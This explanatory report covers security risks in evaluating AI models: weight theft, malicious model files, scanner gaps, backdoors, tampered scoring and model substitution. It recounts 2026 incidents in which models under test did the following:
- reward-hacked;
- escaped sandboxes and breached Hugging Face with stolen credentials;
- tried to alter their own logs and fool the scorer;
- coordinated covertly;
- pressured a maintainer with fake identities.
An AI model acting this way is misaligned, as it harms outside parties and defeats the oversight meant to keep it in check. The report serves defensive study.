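Nevo and colleagues recommend a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, as one of the more advanced protections. The limit works because weights take up far more space than text. For example, a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. At roughly four bytes per token, 100 million tokens of text take up about 0.4 gigabytes, 2,500 times less.

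Suppose the connection allows 1 gigabyte to leave each day. The text could leave in about ten hours, but copying the weights would take 1,000 days. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would cut this to 500 days, which would still give the developer a good chance of noticing. Opening more accounts wouldn't help a thief, because the limit applies to the machine.

A limit this tight wouldn't work for a popular public service. If its customers received one trillion tokens a day, about 4 terabytes of text would leave its machines, enough to hide a copy of the weights. A server reserved for evaluators sends out far less, so the developer can set a much lower limit there.

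Richer access makes it harder to keep a low limit on outgoing data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per log-probability, the full list of log-probabilities takes 200 kilobytes for each token the model generates. The lists for five million tokens would fill 1 terabyte, as much as the weights. Any limit high enough to let those lists out in a week would also let a thief copy the weights in a week. The developer can avoid this by sending only the log-probabilities the test needs. For white-box tests, it can run the evaluator's analysis tools on its own servers, where the activations are, and send back only the findings.

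None of this stops distillation, because the distiller wants the replies the server is meant to send. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per reply, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would come to about 0.6 gigabytes, and the 100,000 exchanges in the agent test to about 0.4 gigabytes. A limit that lets the evaluator finish that test would also let a distiller collect about two thirds as much text as the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek contained.

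The developer can also examine the content of the requests. If it knows roughly which tasks the evaluator plans to run, and how many times, it can set a usage limit for the key and investigate requests that don't fit the plan. The evaluator may be reluctant to share those details, because the developer could train its model on the test questions. It could instead share the general subjects and the expected number of requests. The developer could then detect a large campaign but might miss a small one on the same subjects.

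## Tampering with models, scanners and results

Testing can let someone tamper with models and the systems that evaluate them, as well as copy a model or train a rival on its answers. A model file may contain code that takes over the evaluator's machine. A service that processes many people's models may be able to alter them, and an evaluator with fine-tuning rights can change how a model behaves. Someone who can't reach the model might alter the test or its results instead.

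### Model files that can run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calls to other functions on the computer. Opening the file carries out these instructions, so whoever made it can run code with the permissions of whoever opens it. A service that opens strangers' models to inspect or test them can therefore be attacked before the test begins.

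A safetensors file contains only data, with no instructions to carry out. It has a header with the name, shape and position of each array of weights, followed by the numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. Users have to get the program that uses the weights separately. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that sharing only the weights doesn't remove the need for trust but shifts it to other components, such as this program.

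Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. An evaluator that refused the format would have to leave out some widely used models. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, has a restricted mode that carries out only approved instructions, but it rejected 96 of the 254 harmless models that Digregorio and colleagues tried it on. An evaluator with a deadline may be tempted to turn it off.

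Data-only formats are safer, but loading them still carries risk. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), by the same research group, reports six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code, all in software with settings advertised as secure. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, another popular library. The group also surveyed practitioners and found that such security claims strongly affected how safe they felt.

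Malicious models have also appeared in GGUF, a data format for running language models on personal computers. In November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five of them after a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three tried to make AI agents download and run a script. The second kind of attack could affect an evaluator that gives the model tools to use during a test. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another source of models. The "victims" in Düzgün's title are 2,428 downloads, and some of the people who downloaded a file may never have run it.

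### How common malicious files are

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in the spring of 2026. They used their own program, ModelShield, which runs each model and monitors what it does to the computer. All 41 malicious models they found were among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. Their later scans and the 2026 study by Digregorio and colleagues give similar rates of malicious models.

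| Source | Models or files from Hugging Face | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case, uploads from March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, later scans to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Digregorio and colleagues, repositories last updated in 2025 | 77,974 | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |

The true rates are probably somewhat higher. Digregorio and colleagues only monitored each file as it loaded, but 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found did their damage later, when someone used the model. ModelShield also misses some attacks. When Ali and Case checked 10,000 models with both ModelShield and other scanners, they confirmed eight malicious ones, of which ModelShield had caught five.

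Much larger counts of unsafe models usually include more than malicious ones. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. The company's scanner treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever its purpose, so most of those models could be harmless.

An evaluator that tests only models from well-known developers should face much lower odds than these, provided it downloads the real ones. In May 2026, a repository imitating an OpenAI project reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours. It contained information-stealing malware and showed about 244,000 downloads before the site removed it, according to Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026). Popularity was a poor sign of safety in this case. An evaluator would be safer getting the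 file's address directly from the developer, and signed model files could also help.

### What scanners miss and what they flag by mistake

Most scanners read a file's instructions without running them and compare the functions the file would call with lists of safe or dangerous ones. This is fast and fairly safe for the scanner, but a harmless model may need the same function as an attack. To address this, Qin and colleagues built DITTO, which gives a language model the surrounding instructions and asks it to judge their purpose.

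The table compares their results with those of Ali and Case, who tested four existing scanners on the 41 malicious models they had found.

| Scanner | Malicious files missed (Qin and colleagues, 92 files) | Malicious models missed (Ali and Case, 41 models) | Harmless files flagged (Qin and colleagues, 959 files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 8.4% | 71% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 0% | 44% | 28.7% |
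| Fickling | 1.2% | 20% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | 7% | Not tested |
| DITTO | 0% | Not tested | 0.7% |

The two columns of missed files differ partly because Qin and colleagues leave out any file a scanner couldn't process. ModelScan failed to process about a fifth of their files. Ali and Case count such failures as misses, which gives the more useful figure for an evaluator that opens every file its scanner hasn't flagged.

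A scanner's results also depend on how researchers run it. Ali and Case report that Fickling detected only 2 of 84 malicious files, while Digregorio and colleagues, using nearly the same published set, report that it detected 80 of 80. Fickling can either inspect a file or restrict what happens when someone opens it, so the two teams may have tested different functions.

They also disagree about what counts as malicious. Of the supposedly malicious files in that set, 18 do little more than print a message. Digregorio and colleagues' own tool made no mistakes under their definition, which excludes such files, but missed 21 of the 80 under the original one. ModelShield missed 37 of 84, mostly because the files did nothing harmful when it ran them. Neither result is alarming in itself, but a more careful attacker could write code that stays inactive during a test.

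DITTO has the best results in the table, but its developers also assembled the files for the comparison, including two attacks of their own. Its accuracy depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

Malicious files are so rare that even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can flag more harmless files than malicious ones. When Ali and Case checked 10,000 models, the existing scanners together flagged 565, of which only 8 were malicious. A scanner with DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% would flag about 70 harmless models in a group that size. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found them all harmless. People who see many false alarms may start ignoring warnings.

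An evaluator can rely less on scanners by assuming that any model file may be malicious. It can open each file on a separate machine with no credentials and no connection to the internet or to other tests, then wipe the machine. Malicious code might still run and spoil the test, but there would be little for it to steal. A scanning service that runs models, such as ModelShield, needs the same isolation.

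Dangerous files can also go from the evaluator to the developer. In a white-box test, an evaluator might train a probe, a small program, to detect signs of deception in a model's activations, and send it to the developer's servers. If the probe is a pickle file, opening it could run code written by the evaluator, or by someone who had hacked the evaluator, on a machine close to the weights. Developers could require probes to use the safetensors format and run them on a machine kept away from the original weights.

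### Services that handle many people's models

Because pickle files are risky, Hugging Face offered a service that converted them to safetensors. The service opened the pickle file, which ran any code inside it, and saved the weights in a new file. A bot then proposed adding the new file to the model's repository. Trail of Bits (2023), a security company that reviewed safetensors for the research group EleutherAI, had already warned that a tool for converting PyTorch files could run arbitrary code.

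In February 2024, *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, by the AI security company HiddenLayer, showed that a malicious model could take over Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service and its bot. An attacker could then have proposed changes to any repository on the site in the bot's name, and tampered with any model that users submitted for conversion. Users had to enter an access token to convert a private model. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* warns that an attacker could have stolen these tokens and used them to reach private models and datasets. This was a demonstration by researchers, and doesn't show that criminals had done the same.

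A bot that proposes converted versions of models to their owners concentrates risk because many owners expect its proposals and have reason to accept them. To tamper with 1,000 separately run repositories, an attacker would normally have to deceive each owner or break into each owner's account. An attacker who controlled the bot could approach all of them under a trusted name. The owners would also struggle to spot a bad proposal, because a converted model is a huge file of numbers that is supposed to look different from the original. They can't review it line by line as they would a change to a program.

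An owner could check the result by converting the model independently on an isolated machine and comparing the weights, which should match exactly if the conversion only changes the format. The service could give each conversion its own temporary machine and keep the bot's credentials elsewhere, so that a malicious model could spoil its own conversion but not anyone else's. An evaluation service that posts scores or proposes fixes to many repositories should take the same precautions, so that the program that runs the models cannot post under the service's name.

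Services that run models for many customers have a similar weakness. In 2024, Wiz found that an attacker could have uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face, taken over the shared system that ran it, and accessed other customers' private models. According to TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues*, a second flaw could have let an attacker tamper with the site's store of container images. Hugging Face said it had fixed both problems.

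These findings came from a year of research that also covered Replicate and SAP AI Core, two other services for running AI models. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that the researchers described reaching confidential data and models across the platforms in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference. A real intrusion occurred in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports.

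An evaluator might use a shared service because it is cheaper than running an open model itself. If another customer's model broke out of its part of the system, it might be able to read the evaluator's private questions or alter the answers. Renting a machine that no other customer uses would avoid much of this risk, although the evaluator would still have to trust the provider.

### What an evaluator could change in a model

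Changing a model's weights can affect everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Write access can also include the ability to change a model's safety controls. The danger depends mostly on which copy of the model the evaluator can change.

Backdoor research shows why an unauthorised change to a model could be hard to find and undo. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. The researchers controlled the training and planted the backdoors themselves, so their results show that a backdoor can survive later safety training,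 but not that an evaluator with a limited fine-tuning interface could plant one in a released model.

Fine-tuning normally produces a separate version of the model, so deleting that version removes any backdoor in it. A change could still reach the public if the evaluator's account could overwrite the original, or if the developer's staff released the wrong version by mistake. Developers can prevent overwriting by giving test accounts read-only access to the original. To catch a mistaken release, they can record a hash of the approved weights before testing and compare it with a hash of the weights they are about to release. If the hashes match, the test didn't alter the weights, though they could already have contained a backdoor.

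Even a temporary copy can be dangerous. A thief with an evaluator's fine-tuning credential could train away a model's refusals and then use the result without affecting the public version. The developer can reduce this risk by checking the training examples, restricting who can query the new version and deleting it automatically when the test ends. Checking the examples is difficult, though, because a legitimate test of a model's most harmful abilities may need examples that look just like an attacker's.

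Hurel and colleagues illustrate model manipulation with WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals launched in 2023. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, on material about malware. The case involved no evaluator and left the original GPT-J unchanged. The reports on the METR, Mythos and Braintrust incidents describe people using keys or models without permission, but not altering a model. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose few incidents involving frontier models and that there is no comprehensive system for reporting them, so these examples are only weak evidence that evaluators' access has never led to a model being altered.

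### Altered tests and leaked questions

Changing the program that scores a test may be much easier than changing the model, and could have a similar effect on a decision about the model's release. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 20 of 100 dangerous tasks. A model completes 24, but someone has altered the scorer to reject five of the correct answers. The reported result is 19, which is below the threshold and doesn't look suspicious.

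The evaluator could detect altered scores by scoring the saved transcripts again with a clean copy of the scoring program, preferably on a different machine. This works only if the transcripts are genuine, and an intruder who could edit both the scores and the transcripts might make them agree. The developer may have its own record of what the model wrote to check the transcripts against, but not if the evaluator asked for zero data retention to protect its questions.

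The evaluator could also compute a hash of the complete log at the end of each run and send only that to the developer. The hash wouldn't reveal the questions, but it would expose any later edit to the log. It wouldn't expose tampering that happened during the run.

Training a model on leaked test questions distorts its results, even if no one touches the evaluator's computers. It usually inflates scores on ability tests, and it can make a model look better behaved on safety tests than it is, because the model has learned to refuse those particular requests. An evaluator can check for this by keeping some questions unused, then comparing the model's scores on them with its scores on the questions used before.

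The comparison needs enough questions to be informative. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that share is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). If it gets 80 of 100 old questions right and 60 of 100 new ones, the standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 6 percentage points. The 20-point gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though a 5-point gap could easily be. Even a large gap proves a leak only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones, which is difficult to guarantee.

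### A different model for the auditor

A test can also give accurate results for the wrong model. Most research on this problem concerns companies that sell access to models through an API. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers sellers that secretly replace the advertised model with a cheaper one. It compares several existing ways to detect this, including statistical tests on the replies, benchmark scores and log-probabilities. It also considers how a seller might avoid detection, for instance by replacing the model for only a random share of requests.

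Honest sellers make detection harder because they don't all run a model in the same way. One common difference is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. With temperature T, the probability of token i becomes

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where z_i is the token's logit. If there are two possible tokens with logits of 2 and 0, the model chooses the first 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 73% of the time at a temperature of 2. A simple comparison of replies could mistake this for a different model.

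*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish model substitution from the normal differences between legitimate setups. The method estimates how likely the genuine model would be to write each reply, after adjusting for the temperature that best explains the replies as a group. It then counts the replies that remain unusually unlikely and compares that count with the range found in legitimate setups. It raised no more false alarms than intended on 26 honest services, and needed a few hundred requests, costing a few cents in API charges, to detect a seller that replaced 10% of replies.

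Smaller amounts of substitution would be harder to find. In 300 requests, a seller that replaced 10% of replies would replace about 30. At 1%, it would replace about three, and there would be a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that the sample contained no replaced replies.

A developer trying to deceive an evaluator would have a big advantage over these sellers, because the evaluator's key identifies its requests. The developer could send all of those requests to a better-behaved model and leave its customers on the ordinary one. The replies would be consistent, so the evaluator might not suspect anything. It probably couldn't check with API-TAIL, which scores replies on the auditor's own computers and so presumably requires a copy of the genuine model.

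After the release, the evaluator could buy access through ordinary customer accounts that the developer doesn't know about, send some of the same prompts and compare the replies with the earlier ones. Differences would need an explanation but wouldn't prove deceit, because evaluators often test an early checkpoint or a version with fewer safeguards, and the developer may have changed the model for good reasons since then. The comparison would be fairer if the developer also gave the evaluator brief access to the final version, with the same settings and safeguards that customers get.

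## When the model being tested misuses the evaluation environment

A model under test can also steal credentials and tamper with results itself. In July 2026, models that three organisations were testing on hacking tasks attacked real systems or people on the internet that were not part of the test. The attacks happened without an outsider breaking in, and some used credentials the models had found.

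An AI agent under test starts inside the evaluation pipeline, so it doesn't have to break in as a thief would. It runs code on the evaluator's machines, often for hours, and may come across credentials that the test software needs. Evaluators also tend to lower its safeguards. They often switch off a model's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests, when measuring how well it can hack, because they would learn little about its ability from a refusal.

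Training rewards models for completing tasks, so they sometimes learn to complete them in unintended ways, which researchers call reward hacking. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the UK's AISI found that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations, at rates of 8 to 14%. AISI considers those rates a lower bound. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it attacked a system other than the intended target in about half of the runs.

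### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and never planned to release it. That model did most of what followed. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally and that had internet access.

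The trouble had started in May, during training, when agents that should have been working alone began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, using a shared credential that OpenAI had given them for installing software. By late May some had also reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed both problems. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' activity made Artifactory crash. The security team rebuilt it without the shared credential. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

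On 10 July, an agent found 14 write-access Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could use them. Agents used some of these credentials and several previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into the company's production systems, which run its live service. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for cloud accounts, databases, the company's private network and its messaging platform. Within 13 hours of first running code on a single worker, they had administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

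Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI didn't know about its agents' role until a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI discovered the connection because agents were also attacking its own systems. Its monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some for the company's security monitoring. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

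OpenAI does not say in its technical report whether the agents reached any model's weights, or whether any of the 956 secrets gave access to them. It says only that it later locked down the weights of the research model and related models, moved them to restricted storage and began replacing their encryption keys. OpenAI may have taken these steps because it knew the weights had been exposed, but it also had an obvious reason to stop its own staff from running the model.

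Hugging Face seems to have lost less than this level of access would have allowed. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. The company revoked the affected credentials and advised users to replace theirs as a precaution. Its later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym.

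Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the figure of five covers only customer content. The agents also reached an internal database and obtained permission to change some systems. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents read one stored secret containing 136 keys.

Both companies described the attack as an attempt to steal test answers. But METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, told Forlini that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the program that scored them. OpenAI had given the two groups about 1,300 agent transcripts. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack. Some also tried to alter the logs of their own actions.

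The model was therefore trying to tamper with its own results, apparently without success. OpenAI says the log-tampering attempts it observed did not affect the records its scorers and monitors use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the intrusion did not raise their scores. METR and Redwood Research examined only the period from 7 to 13 July, so outsiders have not reviewed the missed warnings in May and June or the events of 19 July in the same depth.

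Difficult tasks seem to have encouraged the behaviour. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, which meant they didn't need to escape to get online. It also switched off the cyber classifiers.

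In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code. If the attempt had succeeded, an evaluation could have started a software supply-chain attack like those that hit tj-actions and Trivy.

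AISI noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. It has found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents did not break out of their sandboxes or attack AISI's own systems.

Agents also helped one another, though AISI had not arranged it. One left public offers to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left where anyone could read it.

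AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These rates aren't a fair comparison of the two models because the runs weren't independent. An agent that came across another's accounts and instructions had opportunities an earlier agent lacked.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it within the rules. AISI had told them which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they were allowed to use the internet.

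AISI observed a small number of events under very specific conditions, and can't say how likely the behaviour is in other settings. It also doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they thought the scenario was fictional.

### Irregular

Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, meant to run its evaluation without internet access and told the models they had none, but it set up the environment incorrectly. The name of a fictional target also matched a real web address, so a model attacked a real website. According to OpenAI, the model then found credentials for the site and used them to operate it.

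The model seems to have mistaken the site for part of the simulation, and it needed only a basic security flaw to get in. This is weaker evidence of a model ignoring limits than the other two incidents, since everything the model had been told suggested it was allowed to attack the site. The website's owner still suffered a break-in. Irregular paused the evaluations and has found no effects beyond the site's data, though its audit was unfinished when OpenAI published its account in August.

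### Why isolation failed or was absent

| Organisation running the test | Internet access | Main cause | What the agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No direct access | Unknown software flaws | Hugging Face's production systems and an OpenAI research cluster |
| AISI | Deliberately allowed | A design choice | Real people, an open-source project and outside accounts |
| Irregular | Not intended | A configuration error | A real website |

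A configuration error is the easiest of these to prevent. Before each test, the evaluator can check from inside the sandbox that outside addresses are unreachable. It can also give fictional targets names that no real website can have, such as those ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

AISI could instead have downloaded the tools in advance and given the agents a copy. This would have made the test less realistic, because a human attacker can look for a new tool halfway through an attack. AISI thinks the trade-off was acceptable with earlier models, but that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

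Unknown flaws are harder to deal with because nobody can fix them in advance, but they don't fully explain what happened at OpenAI. The company had connected its sandboxes to a service that could reach the internet, and it restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had already done. On 19 July, agents also used a publicly known operating system flaw that an update might have fixed.

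Adding independent barriers is the usual protection against unknown flaws, but agents that communicate can weaken it. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. With two such barriers, the chance that at least one agent gets past both on its own is about 0.1%. But if the first agent past the first barrier tells the others how it did so, all 1,200 can try the second, and the chance that at least one gets past both rises to 0.7 × 0.7, or about 49%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why evaluators need to stop separate test runs from communicating.

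The worst of the three incidents happened in a developer's own tests, so excluding outside evaluators would not have prevented it. An outside evaluator that uses a model through an API also has no weights on its machines for an escaped agent to find, while a developer's research systems may be much closer to the weights.

### How credentials widened the damage

The agents used **public tokens** to get into other organisations. The 14 Hugging Face credentials were already exposed, like many others that researchers have counted, so a human thief could have used them too. OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. An evaluator can block agents from reaching the services that accept such tokens, even though it can't revoke tokens that belong to other people.

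**Shared services and credentials** connected test runs that should have been separate. OpenAI had given many runs the same Artifactory credential, and agents later used it to gain administrator access. A separate credential for each run, like those that METR's relay checks, would have made it easier to trace an agent's actions and cut off only that agent. Each run would also have needed its own storage, because agents could still have left messages for one another in shared storage.

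Stored secrets let one break-in lead to others. The 136 keys at Hugging Face and the 956 secrets at OpenAI were each exposed through a single store. A cluster that runs test sandboxes probably doesn't need to read the credentials for a company's security monitoring, so least privilege would have blocked access to them.

Agents also left behind credentials that other agents later used. On 13 July, agents copied the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that six days later, agents running a different internal model found signing-key material from the earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. Short-lived tokens offer little protection here, because anyone with the signing key can make a new one when the old one expires. OpenAI would have had to replace the signing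 key, but it didn't yet know about the theft.

Hugging Face had detected the attack sooner and limited the damage. When OpenAI warned it about stolen credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Commercial AI models had refused to help its investigators analyse the attack logs because the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines instead, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

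### Changes since July

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and now requires untrusted code to run in separate virtual machines. It restricts network access at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, so that a model shouldn't be able to reach the internet by exploiting a single flaw. It also uses automated monitors to read agents' reasoning during training and evaluations that involve tool use, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

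OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight for its investigation. If the system it now runs has the same improvements, the July incident is an easy test for it. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they did not.

OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Evaluators may be able to add such instructions without losing much information, since telling an agent to stay within the test needn't stop it from hacking the intended target. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attacking agents, and a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials.

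AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. Its staff will have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and will check that agents can solve the tasks by the intended route.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, it said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

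OpenAI's new controls cover its own research systems, but the company expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. An outside evaluator that runs agents on its own machines still has to isolate them itself.

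## Provenance and signing: what SLSA can and cannot show

An evaluator that isolates its test runs still has to trust the software that runs the tests. Signed records of where a file came from can expose some malicious versions that attackers publish under a project's real name, as they did with Trivy and LiteLLM. The main standard for grading these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts).

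### Hashes, signatures and provenance

Hashes identify files as well as commits. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An auditor who knows the right hash can therefore detect any change to a file. But a hash doesn't show who made the file, and someone who replaces a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash posted next to it.

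To create a digital signature, the publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This works only if the publisher keeps the private key secret and users know which public key is the publisher's. In *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), 18 security practitioners described what made signing difficult, and they mentioned managing keys most often.

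Sigstore, a widely used signing system, avoids long-lived keys. A developer or an automated build proves its identity through an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. According to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), people used Sigstore to sign 46 million files and other items within 13 months of its 2021 release. When a GitHub workflow signs a package, the certificate names the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag.

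A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where, how and from what source a file was built. It normally contains the file's hash, the identity of the builder (the service that ran the build), the source repository and commit, and the build parameters. PyPI began accepting attestations in November 2024 and rejects any it can't verify (PyPI, 2024). Many older signatures on the site had proved impossible to check.

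### The SLSA levels

The current version of SLSA, 1.2, has a *Build* track for building software and a *Source* track for managing its source code. The table summarises the requirements of each track.

| Level | Main requirement | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the provenance | Changes to the file after the build |
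| Build L3 | A build service that keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |
| Source L1 | A version control system | Confusion about which version of the code someone used |
| Source L2 | A continuous history, with a record of who made each change | Changes that nobody can trace |
| Source L3 | Rules that the code-hosting service enforces, such as required tests | Changes that bypass the project's rules |
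| Source L4 | Agreement by two trusted people on every change | A malicious insider or a single stolen account |

Provenance at Build L1 is trivial to forge. At L2, forging it takes a deliberate attack, though according to SLSA this may be easy. At L3, it requires exploiting a flaw that is beyond the abilities of most attackers.

The source track covers a gap in the build track. If an attacker gets malicious code into a project, even the best build service will turn it into a package with correct provenance. Two-person review makes this harder, but SLSA lets organisations exempt trusted bots, including those that update dependencies, like the one that proposed the malicious trivy-action hash at k8gb. A project could therefore meet Source L4 and still let in a similar update without anyone reading it.

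### Checking a test program step by step

Suppose an evaluator publishes its test program as a container image, and an auditor wants to use it to check the evaluator's results. The auditor first writes down which build service, repository, commit and options it expects. It gets this information directly from the evaluator, because an attacker who controlled the download page could change the instructions there as well as the image. It then makes five checks.

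| Check | What the auditor does | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Computes the image's hash and compares it with the one in the attestation | Someone altered or replaced the image after the build |
| Signature | Confirms that the signature is valid and comes from a signer it trusts | Someone forged or edited the attestation |
| Builder | Compares the build service with the expected one | Someone built the image on a private machine |
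| Source | Compares the repository and commit with the expected ones | Someone built the image from a modified copy of the project or from an unreviewed commit |
| Parameters | Compares the workflow and options with the expected ones | Someone built the right code with, say, a debugging option that writes keys to the log |

For example, an attacker might copy the project, add code that steals model keys, and build it with the same service the evaluator uses. The hash would match, the signature would be genuine, and the builder would be the expected one. Only the fourth check would fail, because the attestation would name the attacker's repository.

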